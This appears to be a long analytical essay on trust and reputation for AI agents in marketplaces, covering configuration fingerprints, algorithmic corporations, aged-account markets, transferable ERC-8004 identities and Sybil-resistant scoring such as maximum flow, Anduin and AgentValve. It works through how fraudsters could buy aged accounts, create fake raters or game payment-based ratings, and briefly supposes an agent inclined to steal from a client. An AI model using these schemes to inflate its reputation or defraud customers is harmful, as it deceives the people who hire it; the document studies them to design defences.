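Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a scheme called BAID that ties an agent to its operator and its program. The operator passes an identity check and registers the agent on a blockchain. The agent's identifier is a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, which does not reveal the code. When the agent deals with someone, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the program now running matches the fingerprint, without disclosing the program. The proof fails if the operator has substituted different code. A biometric check is meant to ensure that only the registered owner can activate the agent.

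Such a fingerprint is only as good as its coverage. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) points out that BAID leaves out model weights and any configuration outside the registered program, so an agent could run exactly the right program while calling a different model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, widen the fingerprint:

BAID = *H*(program ‖ *H*(configuration) ‖ user ‖ salt)

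Here *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint, and the bars join the inputs together. The program is included as a cryptographic commitment, and the salt is a random number. The configuration can include hashes of the weights and the prompt template, as well as the rules on tools and safety. An operator that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic does not have the weights, so it cannot hash them. The provider would have to vouch for which model it was serving.

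*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a zero-knowledge proof that a piece of code is safe does not show that the agent now dealing with a customer runs that code. The paper suggests using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can certify which code it is running. A language model inside one could inspect an operator's private code and issue a score tied to the code's hash. Customers could then apply the score to any output that carries a certificate with the same hash.

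In Zhang and colleagues' prototype, producing a proof took roughly 39 to 48 seconds for chains of up to 32 steps, and just over three minutes when the last step contained 16 kilobytes of data, or a few pages of text. Checking a proof took about 70 milliseconds in either case. Because proving every step of a model's reasoning would take too much computation, Zhang and colleagues propose a check when the agent starts, periodic audits of its log, and detailed proofs only in a dispute.

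Hu and colleagues propose that any change to an agent's model, prompt, tools or memory should trigger a new evaluation and reset its record, but they list how small a change should count as an open problem. A hash doesn't show the size of a change, since adding a comma alters it as completely as replacing the model.

Restarting the record after every change would leave customers with very little evidence. If the invoice agent did 150 jobs a year and its configuration changed every month, no version would collect more than about 12 jobs, and 12 clean jobs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. An agent that wrote to its memory on every job would never build a record. Operators might also put off security fixes to protect their scores. But ignoring small changes is also risky, because Rabanser and colleagues found that even a reworded instruction can make an agent do worse.

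A chain of versions allows a compromise between keeping the full record and resetting it. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each new fingerprint is a hash of the old fingerprint, a digest of the update and the operator's signature. Customers can then check that the present version descends from the one that earned the ratings, and give the older ratings partial weight. If the firm counts each of the previous version's 300 clean jobs as a tenth of a job, the Beta formula gives 31/32, or 96.9%, compared with 99.7% at full weight and 50% after a complete reset. The figure of a tenth is a guess, but the operator could justify a better one by running both versions on the same test jobs.

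Even a perfect fingerprint of an agent's configuration would not reveal that the agent had always been inclined to steal on large jobs, and it would not protect the agent from hostile text in a document.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues would assign responsibility to a new kind of company. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies a lasting group of AI systems with coherent goals. They think the law needs both, because an owner who has taken reasonable care may still be unable to predict or monitor what an agent does.

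Their example of why thick identity matters is a pair of twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences. Penalties work only if they fall on everyone who shares the goal and would feel the loss, and this would also be true of a swarm of agents.

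The proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners must be on public record, and its every action must carry its digital certificate. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other agents. A record attached to an A-corp would remain even if every agent inside it were replaced.

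Arbel and colleagues expect control over resources, rather than philosophy, to settle which AI systems belong together. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. Its managers would therefore have reason to give authority only to systems that share their goals, and to audit those systems regularly. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Over time, the survivors should act like coherent agents that avoid causing harm because paying damages would reduce their resources.

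The ownership part of the proposal is the more convincing one because it gives customers a lasting party that can lose something, whichever agent does the work. Hu and colleagues call the A-corp a constructive complement to their diagnosis, but note that it does not make the agent itself accountable to its reputation. It also does not make a past record predictive, because an A-corp could switch models overnight. Customers would still need to know when the configuration changes.

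The prediction that A-corps will become coherent is more doubtful. It requires managers to recognise which other systems share their goals, but Arbel and colleagues warn that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. Market selection works slowly, and an A-corp may harm its customers before it fails. Legal identity also doesn't guarantee that an A-corp has enough to lose. One with $5,000 in assets would risk little by cheating on a job that gave it access to $200,000, unless its owners were also liable.

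## Account age and the trade in aged accounts

Account age is easy to check and nobody can speed it up, whereas an operator can replace an agent's model in minutes and arrange false ratings in an afternoon. A customer might therefore treat age as a sign of commitment, since anyone planning a quick fraud would have had to open the account years earlier.

Age is also informative if platforms remove bad accounts over time, because the ones that survive should be more honest on average. This depends on the accounts being active, since a platform has little to detect in an idle one. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants between June 2012 and April 2013, with Twitter's permission. Twitter suspended only 8% of the accounts that stayed idle.

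Suppose 10% of new accounts are fraudulent and the platform never removes an honest one. If it catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts within two years, only about 1% of the two-year-old accounts will be fraudulent. But if the accounts sit idle and it catches only 8% of the fraudulent ones, the share falls only to 9.3%, so two years of idleness are almost no evidence that an account's owner is honest.

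### Waiting in bulk

One person can let a thousand accounts age as easily as one. If each account costs 10 cents to open and the platform removes 8% of them, the 920 that survive cost about 11 cents each, however long the owner waits. The delay also matters only at the start, because someone who opens ten accounts a day has no two-year-old accounts for the first two years but gets ten more every day after that.

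Honest newcomers can't spread the cost this way. If the invoice agent's operator expects 150 jobs a year at $200 each, a one-month wait for new accounts would cost the operator about $2,500 in lost sales, while a fraudster who already had a stock of older accounts would lose nothing.

Many platforms use such rules anyway, often combined with a minimum amount of activity. On English Wikipedia, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" once it is four days old and has made ten edits. Its owner can then create articles and edit pages that have a basic level of protection. "Extended confirmed" status takes 30 days and 500 edits, and lets the owner edit pages on some of the most disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict.

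These waiting periods stop someone from opening an account in anger and vandalising a protected page the same day, but they do much less against people who plan ahead. The merchants Thomas and colleagues studied held accounts for a median of 31 days before selling them, and one merchant's stock had a median age of 323 days. Accounts like these would have met Wikipedia's 30-day requirement, but not its 500-edit requirement.

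The edits take more work. At two minutes each, 500 edits take a person about 17 hours, and they must be repeated for every account. An AI agent could make small edits much faster and more cheaply, so activity thresholds are likely to offer less protection as agents improve. Wikipedia's rules forbid trivial edits made only to reach a higher level, but enforcement depends on somebody noticing them.

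Twitter used age differently, disabling new accounts on weak early signs of misbehaviour but requiring much stronger evidence against older ones to avoid locking out legitimate users. This is a sensible way to limit mistakes, but it also gave spammers a reason to pay for older accounts, which merchants advertised as "pre-aged".

Checking how the accounts were created worked better. Thomas and colleagues built a classifier from the merchants' naming patterns and sign-up behaviour, and it flagged several million suspect accounts. Twitter disabled 95% of the merchants' accounts, including many not yet used for spam. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% arrived already suspended. The classifier worked on past registrations, but the researchers did not expect it to stay accurate once merchants adapted.

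### What accounts sell for

In 2012 and 2013, Thomas and colleagues bought accounts for between 1 and 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents, and merchants filled 70% of orders within a day. Requirements that added a cost to each account raised the price. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost 56% more than those without. Merchants asked 10 cents for an ordinary Facebook account and between 45 cents and $1.50 for one with a verified phone number.

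More recent prices show the same effect. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduces an index of what vendors charge for the text-message verification needed to open an account, covering more than 500 platforms and drawing on four large vendors at a time. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, compared with 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in the United Kingdom. The researchers attribute the high Japanese price to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo identification. Unlike a waiting period, such rules raised the cost of every account.

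The index covers only the cost of making new accounts. Most of the evidence on old accounts comes from advertisements. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* (2024) reports more than 100 newly registered domains whose sites claimed to sell aged or already verified accounts. The same security company's *SecuritySnack* (2026) surveyed several such sites in August 2026. One of them listed new X accounts at $9 each or $40 for five, and old ones at $20 each or $95 for five, so age slightly more than doubled the price. These are one shop's advertised prices, and the listing does not give the accounts' exact ages.

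Accounts that come with an audience can cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Acharya and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 listings collected from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $17 for an X account, $298 for Instagram and $759 for YouTube. Over 70% of the accounts with visible profiles were less than three and a half years old.

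| Source | Period | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 2012–13 | Twitter account bought in bulk, new or stockpiled | $0.04 (median) |
| Beluri and colleagues | February–June 2024 | Existing X account | $17 (median asking price) |
| University of Cambridge | July 2024–July 2025 | Text-message verification for a new X account | $0.10 (average) |
| DomainTools | August 2026 | One new X account | $9 (one shop) |
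| DomainTools | August 2026 | One old X account | $20 (same shop) |

The prices are not directly comparable, since a verification is only one part of an account and accounts cost more singly than in bulk. But they are all tiny compared with what a successful fraud can bring in. At the prices in the last two rows, the old account costs $11 more than the new one. For a fraud worth $2,000, the old account is the better purchase if age raises the chance of success by more than 0.55 percentage points, or about one extra success in 180 attempts. If the fraud is worth $200,000, as it might be for someone with access to the firm's books, one extra success in 18,000 attempts would be enough.

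Some buyers want an account because it has already passed a platform's threshold. In *How much does a TikTok account cost?*, Mantzarlis (2026) counted more than 2,000 TikTok accounts for sale in one WhatsApp group over five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235. Most sellers promised that the accounts were ready to earn money through TikTok's shop or its payments to creators.

Other accounts on sale may be stolen. DomainTools suspects this is true of old Reddit accounts with high scores from other users, because such scores used to take years of real participation to earn. A stolen account's history can be entirely genuine, but it gives no information about the person now using the account.

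### Who buys a good name

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a similar trade in firms' names, where a firm's only asset is its name and customers cannot see when the name changes owners. In this model, names are always actively traded, and no equilibrium, or stable outcome, exists in which only good sellers buy good names.

If only good sellers bought good names, customers would trust anyone who had one, which would make the names attractive to bad sellers too. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, point out that in Tadelis's model bad newcomers also have a particular interest in buying, because they can't build a reputation through good work as good newcomers can.

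If the invoice agent's account were for sale, an honest operator who bought it would earn the premium for a good name, about $16 a job, from the first day. If building an equally good record would otherwise take a year, the account would be worth about $2,400 to that operator. A thief who expected to steal $5,000 before anybody complained would pay up to $5,000. If customers never gave the agent access to more than $1,000, the honest operator would outbid the thief. The more access customers give on the strength of a record, the more likely a thief is to outbid everyone else for it.

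Making sales visible might solve the problem. Hakenes and Peitz studied the sale of doctors' practices in Germany, where patients can see that a new doctor has arrived. A guide for German doctors estimates that about 30% of privately insured patients, who bring in higher fees, leave after a sale. In their model, patients find out how good the new doctor is after one treatment. A bad doctor would soon lose the most valuable patients, so good doctors are willing to pay more for a practice that has many of them. Patients can then reasonably trust the buyer. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, also finds that names can keep their value when customers see them change hands, and that competent firms can set themselves apart.

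Agent marketplaces differ from medical practices in ways that favour bad buyers. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, only a doctor's own patients know the doctor's reputation, and its value comes from repeat visits. A marketplace score attracts strangers, who may hire the agent only once. A dishonest operator with access to a firm's accounts might also empty them on the first job, whereas a bad doctor collects one fee before the patient leaves.

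*The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism* also offers an argument for keeping sales hidden. It says that an owner close to retirement will keep working hard if there is a good name to sell at the end. If customers can see changes of ownership, the market for names may collapse and this incentive may disappear. The incentive matters because complaints about eBay sellers rose just before they left the market. But hiding a sale puts the new owner's first customers at risk for the benefit of the old owner's last ones.

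In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, Marvel and Ye (2008) argue that being able to sell a trademark at retirement helps good sellers, but that the trade can also lower what they earn from their reputations while they are still working. In their model, a ban on selling names raises welfare when entering the market is expensive. Opening an agent account is usually cheap, so the result does not clearly support a ban on selling agent accounts.

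### What buyers do with old accounts

In 2022, more than 22,000 Twitter users found that they were following an account affiliated with Paraguay's ruling party. They had followed the account for news about vaccination sites, but its owners had allegedly sold it. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) uses this case to introduce a study of YouTube, where such changes are easier to trace because each channel keeps the same identifier even if its owner changes its name, description and videos.

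Between October 2024 and March 2025, Cuevas and colleagues followed 4,641 channels that sellers had advertised on one marketplace. Of the channels that changed hands, 53% later posted material on subjects that YouTube's policies regulate, such as finance and politics. Much of this material may have been within the rules, and YouTube often imposed no penalty. The channels tended to gain subscribers after changing hands. One channel with 1.19 million subscribers had posted entertaining facts, mostly in videos made with AI tools, and then became a political news channel with no trace of its old identity. Cuevas and colleagues think cheap AI content has helped the market grow by lowering the cost of building an audience to sell.

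They also compared two snapshots of about 1.4 million channels and estimated that 0.25% had taken on an unrelated identity within three months. At that rate, about 2% would do so over two years. These figures include channels whose owners changed direction without selling, and they miss channels whose buyers kept the old appearance, as someone planning a fraud would have reason to do.

Even a few hidden sales lower the value of everyone's record. In the earlier example, the firm was left with a 5.9% chance that an agent with 300 clean jobs was waiting to steal. Suppose that 2% of accounts with such records have secretly changed hands, and that 30% of the buyers are thieves. The chance of theft on the $200,000 job rises to 6.4%, and the expected loss rises from about $11,800 to $12,700. If 10% of the accounts had changed hands, it would be about $16,600. Honest operators who have never sold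 an account would bear part of this cost, because customers cannot tell them apart from the buyers.

### When an agent's identity is for sale

Most platforms forbid the sale of accounts, but some systems for agents allow it by design. Under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries, each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to another wallet. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the registry files feedback under the token's number. A transfer clears the address where customers send payment but leaves the feedback in place, so whoever buys the token gets the whole history.

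Age is an especially poor guide in a system this new. The registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, so no identity there can be a year old in December 2026. Users registered more than 13,000 identities on the first day, including 182 in one transaction, so anyone who wants one of the oldest identities has thousands to choose from. On older platforms, an account can be older than the agent using it. If an agent posts from an account opened in 2015, a person or a much simpler program must have produced the account's early history.

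A buyer of the token may not get the agent with it. In *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about the standard, a developer imagines someone buying the token of a trading agent that has made a 200% profit and has a perfect score. The buyer also gets the same software, runs it with new money and loses 20%. The developer blames changing markets and the randomness of language models, and doubts that the score is of much use. A good record over many trades could still be informative, but the developer is right to doubt the score's use in a sale, because the token carries only a number and a history. The buyer has to get the model, instructions and memory separately. After a sale, customers may therefore be dealing with a different owner and a different agent under the same ratings.

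Another contributor to the thread wants to make reputation easier to trade. Agents with good histories would earn reputation tokens, which they could sell, use in place of part of a deposit, or lend to newcomers as an endorsement. If the newcomer misbehaved, the lender would lose some of the tokens. Lending could work well, because the lender would have a reason to check the newcomer first. Selling them is harder to defend, because it would let anyone with enough money look experienced.

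### Restricting transfers

A registry could issue non-transferable tokens, which cannot be moved from one wallet to another. An owner could still sell the private key that controls the wallet, but the buyer would have no way to be sure that the seller had not kept a copy. Buyers in existing account markets face a similar risk. Thomas and colleagues deliberately left the passwords on their purchased accounts unchanged, and found that the merchants or other people logged back into 10% of them. Someone who buys an ordinary account can change the password, but many wallets have a single key that nobody can replace. Non-transferable tokens should therefore make stolen or purchased histories less attractive, without ending the trade.

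They would also cause trouble for honest operators. An operator whose key has leaked needs to move the agent to a safe wallet, and one who sells a business may want to pass on its agents. Some wallets run on a program that lets the owner replace a leaked key, but this also lets a seller hand over full control without moving the token.

Many transfers are not sales. Xiong and colleagues found one platform account that had registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, apparently as a service to users. A registry could allow transfers like these by locking each token only after its first rating.

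A milder option is to tell customers when an identity has a new owner. Blockchains already record every transfer of a token, so a marketplace could show the date of the latest transfer and separate the ratings from before and after it. Customers may ignore this, just as YouTube subscribers stayed with channels whose names and subjects had completely changed. Software that chooses agents automatically could be more reliable, because its operator can set it to discount ratings from before the last transfer.

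Resetting the record on transfer would make the token's history worthless to a buyer, but it would also throw away useful evidence if the new owner kept the same agent running. If the new owner could prove that the configuration had not changed, the earlier ratings would still help customers predict how well the agent does ordinary jobs. The ratings would not show whether the new owner was honest or had much to lose, so a customer might reasonably rely on them for a $200 job and ignore them for a $200,000 one.

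The main difficulty with notices and resets is that they apply only to sales the registry can detect. If an official transfer erases the record, a seller will get a better price by handing over the key privately, and customers will see an old account with a long, unbroken history. Discounting the record only partly would still tempt sellers to do this, but less strongly.

None of these measures would detect the sale of a company. If the company that runs the invoice agent is sold, its name, wallet, key and token can all stay the same while somebody else takes control. Some countries publish the names of company owners and directors, so a customer could check for changes. The firm could also require its supplier to report any change of control, and could cut off access to its books until it had checked the new owners. To enforce that term, it would need to know which company or person it had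 a contract with.

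## Sybil attacks: one operator behind many agents

An account's record can mislead the firm even if nobody has sold the account or changed its agent. The fourth premise is that the record reflects real dealings with independent parties, and 300 good ratings are no evidence of reliability if the operator wrote them all. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the usual name for this kind of fraud, in which one party poses as many. The paper discusses networks that store copies of a file with several strangers so that no single stranger can lose or alter it. If the strangers are all the same person, the extra copies give no protection, just as extra ratings from one operator add no evidence.

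A Sybil attacker runs many identities at once so that others will count them as separate witnesses. A whitewasher needs only one identity at a time, dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one.

Running many agents is not an attack in itself. A company may have one agent for invoices, another for travel and a thousand copies of a third. Customers learn more about how the copies perform if the copies openly pool their records, but they learn nothing from ratings that the copies give one another while posing as customers.

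### Why strangers cannot prove they are separate

Douceur distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a company, from the identities it presents to others. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a participant can only test strangers directly or rely on the word of those it has already accepted.

Two strangers can prove they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. A marketplace might send every account a computational puzzle and demand all the answers within a minute. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. If that participant has an ordinary laptop, somebody who rents the computing power of 10,000 laptops can open 10,000 accounts. If the marketplace tests accounts at different times, one computer can pass for any number of accounts by taking the tests one after another.

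Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a marketplace accepts any account that ten existing members vouch for. An attacker who gets ten accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with a single laptop can present a different identity to each group of ten members. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can end up with 100 accepted accounts.

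To rule out a Sybil attack without an authority, all participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same moment, and the number of identities required to vouch for a new one would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants. Douceur argues that no large network can meet these conditions.

The authority may be an organization that people don't think of as an authority. A network that identifies its members by internet address relies on the bodies that allocate addresses. A marketplace that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies, though this can give little protection, since verifications for some platforms sell for ten cents. An authority could also certify that each account holder is a different person, which would limit fake raters but would not show whether anyone's agent does good work.

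The result shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is profitable. An operator can reuse the same computing power for many accounts, but must pay a non-refundable fee again for each one. At $10 an account, 300 fake raters would cost $3,000, which is too much to spend on winning a $200 job but little for someone who expects to steal $200,000.

### Copying the whole network

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric method of scoring reputation can be Sybil-proof, except the trivial one that gives everyone the same score. A method is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and would stay the same if everybody swapped names. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can use extra identities to draw level with or overtake someone who ranked higher. The theorem covers even symmetric methods that try to detect fake raters from the whole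 pattern of ratings, including who rated the raters. Google's PageRank does something similar for web pages, giving more weight to links from pages that themselves have many good links.

The proof works by copying. In the left half of this drawing, an arrow means that one agent has given another a good rating.

```
   Real accounts            Accounts D creates

        C                          C′
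        ↓                          ↓
    B ⇄ A ← D                 B′ ⇄ A′ ← D′
```

A has three good ratings, B has one, and C and D have none, so most scoring methods rank A above D. D then opens four accounts and has them rate one another in the same pattern. The two groups are identical except for their names, so a symmetric method, which ignores names, must give A′, the copy of A, the same score as A. D therefore controls an account that scores as high as the top-rated agent, without having done any work. The same trick works against any symmetric method that initially ranked another agent above D.

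D does not always have to copy so much. Loiseau's lecture notes in *Network Economics* (2016) include a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric method, including PageRank, is safe even if the attacker can add only one account.

### Starting from someone you know

The copying trick fails if the firm measures trust from its own position. The firm has dealt with A, or with someone who has, but has no such connection to A′, so swapping the names would make a difference.

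One way to measure this is by maximum flow. Each link between two parties has a capacity, such as the amount one has paid the other, and a stranger's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the firm. Suppose the firm trusts a bookkeeper up to $500 and a translator up to $300. The translator trusts H, an honest agent, up to $200. The bookkeeper trusts M up to $50, without knowing that M belongs to a fraudster. The fraudster creates 1,000 fake accounts, has M trust each of them up to $1 million, and has them all vouch for T, another of the fraudster's agents.

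```
Firm —$500→ Bookkeeper —$50→ M —$1,000,000→ fakes —$1,000,000→ T
Firm —$300→ Translator —$200→ H
```

H scores $200. T scores $50, because everything that reaches T must pass through the bookkeeper's link to M. Adding another million fakes would leave T's score at $50. In general, the maximum flow between two parties equals the smallest total capacity of the links that must be cut to separate them. The fraudster can add as many fakes and links as it likes on its own side of the cut, but only honest parties can increase the capacity of the links that cross it.

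The fraudster may still be able to improve its rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose an honest agent, K, gets $50 of trust through M and $20 through the translator. K's score is $70 and M's is $50. If M withdraws its support, K's score falls to $20 and M ranks higher. Loiseau states that maximum flow prevents attackers from raising their own scores but not from improving their rank. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that it prevents both, perhaps because they assume that members report honestly.

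### A thousand accounts with $50 each

A more serious gap is that, although T's score cannot exceed $50, each of the 1,000 fakes can also score $50. If the firm pays any agent in advance up to its score, it could lose $50,000 because of one $50 link.

Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, studied this problem in networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing systems. They call an attack strongly beneficial if the work the attacker and its fake identities obtain can grow without limit relative to the real work the attacker does. An attack is weakly beneficial if the attacker or a fake identity gets work that would otherwise have gone to someone else, without lowering the attacker's score.

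Whether a system can avoid strongly beneficial attacks depends on how many others a trusted member can pass trust on to. Seuken and Parkes prove that if there is no limit, such attacks are always possible, assuming that names and idle accounts don't affect scores and that nobody gains by misreporting. The system can't distinguish a real newcomer who has worked for the trusted member from a fake one that the member falsely claims has done so. If it rewards one, it must reward the other, and the attacker can create as many fakes as it likes.

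Limiting how much trust passes through each recommender can stop these attacks. In the method Seuken and Parkes propose, I keep a balance for every member who has worked for me. The balance rises when that member does more work for me and falls when I work for somebody because that member recommended them. Once the balance is empty, that member's recommendations no longer count. In the firm's case, the first fake could use up the $50 and leave nothing for the other 999.

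The attacker can still give that one useful recommendation to a fake, so the attack remains weakly beneficial. Seuken and Parkes show that a system could prevent this by also lowering a recommender's score whenever someone it recommended receives work. But honest members would then do better to recommend no one.

Stannat and colleagues use a stricter definition of the work an attack requires. In a 2011 version of the impossibility proof, Seuken and Parkes counted this work as zero, even though the attacker had already done real work for an honest member. They accepted the correction, and their 2014 theorem counts that work.

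Stannat and colleagues then work out what a scoring method must do to keep the attacker's gains finite. An attacker can recommend many fakes side by side or arrange them in a chain, each recommending the next, and more complicated attacks combine the two. Fakes placed side by side must not score more in total than one would alone, so M's 1,000 fakes would share $50, or five cents each. Scores along a chain must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the first fake scores $25 and each later one half as much, even an endless chain adds up to only $50. The method must also meet some conditions on paths, for example that a score never exceeds the weakest link on the path that earned it, and that extra paths add no more than they would on their own.

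This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it only requires an attacker's return to be finite. An attacker could get back three times what it put in without breaking the rule. The protection also lowers honest agents' scores. If the bookkeeper recommends ten good agents, they have to share its trust too, so each scores less than its work deserves.

### Rating agents by who pays them

Agents that buy services leave payment records, which are harder to fake than ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the stablecoin company Circle, uses these records to rate providers. Its data come from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services within an ordinary web request. They cover 66 million payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent.

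Anduin rates a provider only if a short chain of payments links it to the buyer. Some other buyer must have paid both the candidate and a provider that the first buyer has also paid. An attacker can easily create that other buyer and have it pay the attacker's own service, since the money comes straight back minus a fee of about 1.7 cents. But the attacker can't forge a payment from the real buyer, so to complete the chain, the fake buyer has to spend real money with a provider that the real buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's score cannot exceed the amount spent this way, however many fake buyers take part.

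Suppose a buyer has paid a provider $4. A second buyer has paid both that provider and a candidate $8 each, and a third has paid them $1 each. The candidate's maximum flow is $4, because all the trust must pass through the first buyer's $4 payment. Many candidates are held to the same limit, and plain maximum flow produced ties for 78% of the buyers tested. The version that Ramji and colleagues prefer multiplies the buyer's payment by the number of other buyers who link the provider to the candidate. Here that raises both the payment's capacity and the candidate's score to $8, so a provider gets credit for having several customers.

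A test of Anduin's ratings used 90 days of payments to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 813 went on to pay a suitable new provider within 30 days. Anduin's preferred version ranked the right provider first for 22.8% of those 813, from lists that averaged 381 candidates. Ranking providers by their number of customers put the right one first for 3.7%. Collaborative filtering, which here counts how many buyers who share a provider with the buyer have also paid the candidate, did about as well as Anduin, at 23.2%.

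These figures measure how well a rating predicts buyers' choices, which may not serve the buyers well. A payment looks the same on the blockchain whether the customer was cheated or satisfied. In 51% of cases, a buyer had paid a given provider only once, either because it needed nothing more or because it was disappointed.

### What 20% and 23 times mean

The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in total. Ramji and colleagues simulated an attacker with unlimited fake buyers and calculated the least it would have to spend to put its own provider at the top of all 813 lists. The attacker would have to spend $8,259 under the preferred version of Anduin, which is 20% of the buyers' total, and $358 under collaborative filtering. Anduin therefore makes the attack about 23 times as expensive.

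The 20% is a share of the buyers' past spending and isn't directly related to how much the attacker could steal. It comes to about $10 per buyer, so the attack would be profitable if the fake provider could take more than that from the average victim. The cost also depends heavily on the attacker's aim.

| Attacker's aim | Cost under collaborative filtering | Cost under Anduin's preferred version |
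|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| A place in the top 5 for all 813 | $138 | $1,661 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 | $50 | $554 |
| First place for the 79 biggest buyers | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place for the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |

The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, so $291 is only 2.3% of its spending. That row matters most to a firm with a lot to lose, because a thief would not need to fool the other 812 buyers. The $291 cost is 156 times the cost under collaborative filtering, but it would hardly deter an attacker seeking $200,000.

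Counting the different days on which a buyer paid a provider gave slightly better predictions, ranking the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers. It would also force an attacker to wait. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main cost comparison because they could not put a dollar price on waiting. But as with aged accounts, an attacker can have a thousand fake buyers wait through the same month.

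### Limiting the payment at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses trust links to decide whether a payment may go ahead. A blockchain program checks that enough unused trust connects the payer to the recipient, then transfers the money and reserves that amount of trust on every link between them. Good or neutral feedback from the payer frees the reserved trust, and bad feedback removes it permanently.

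This stops 1,000 fakes from scoring $50 each, because they all now draw on the same link. Once the firm had paid T $50, it could not pay any of the other fakes until it had given feedback on T. If it reported a fraud, the bookkeeper's link to M would be used up, and the firm's own trust in the bookkeeper would fall by $50. Honest agents together can never have more at risk than the total capacity of the links from honest parties to dishonest ones. With two such links of $10 each, the limit is $20, even if the attacker claims trust of up to $1,000 between its own accounts.

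An attacker could harm honest sellers by buying from them and then complaining, since each complaint destroys trust along the whole path. Under AgentValve's rules, attackers can make such purchases only after they have paid honest sellers and left good feedback, and no path can exceed a fixed number of links. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage to links between honest agents is at most the amount the attackers have paid honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum path length. With a maximum of four links, $100 of payments could destroy up to $300 of trust, and a competitor might consider that worth the cost.

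In tests based on Ethereum transactions and artificial workloads, the money at risk stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $200 job but several times the price of the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

The limit covers only the payment, not what an agent with access to the firm's books could take. It also does little about errors the firm doesn't notice, because good feedback makes the reserved trust available again.

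### Who gets left out

Methods that start from the customer's own connections cannot rate providers with no connection to that customer. Under Anduin, a new provider has no rating until a connected buyer risks buying from it, and a new buyer sees no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from a list of approved providers. AgentValve relies on a set of trusted accounts, from which a new provider can buy its first link. Both solutions bring back a small version of the central authority that Douceur thought such systems needed.

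An established agent can be shut out too. The invoice agent may have 300 real, satisfied customers, but it will score zero if none of them has any connection with the firm. It also can't display a single score on its page, because each customer would calculate a different one.

Sparse data make this worse. In the 90 days of data that Ramji and colleagues used, only 3,649 providers had been paid by at least two buyers, the minimum for inclusion. Even among the 813 buyers in the test, 9% went on to choose a provider that no chain of payments reached. With only 15 days of data, the figure was almost 30%. Some chains are also misleading, because several agents may share one wallet, which makes their purchases look like those of a single buyer with very mixed needs.

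The protection also depends on the judgement of every honest party along the way. If the translator in the earlier example starts to trust one of the fakes up to $100, T's score rises from $50 to $150, even though the firm has made no mistake.

Anduin's guarantee assumes that the attacker does not run any provider the buyer has already paid. An attacker could get around this by first selling a cheap, good service. Suppose the firm pays that service $1. Fake buyers can now pay it too, and the money goes back to the attacker. Under the preferred version's formula, each fake buyer could then add $1 to the score of the attacker's second, dishonest service. A thousand of them would raise the score to $1,000 for about $34 in fees. Plain maximum flow would hold it at $1, but it predicts buyers' choices less well.

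## What the ERC-8004 registries have recorded about agents

Anduin bases its ratings on payments, which cost money to fake. Under the ERC-8004 standard, nearly anyone can rate an agent for a transaction fee. The ratings are public, so researchers have been able to check how many reflect real dealings with independent parties.

### How the registries work

The standard describes three registries, each a public program on a blockchain. To list an agent in the Identity Registry, an operator sends the program a transaction and receives a numbered token. The token can link to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. The operator can add this link later. If the file is on an ordinary website, the operator can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain.

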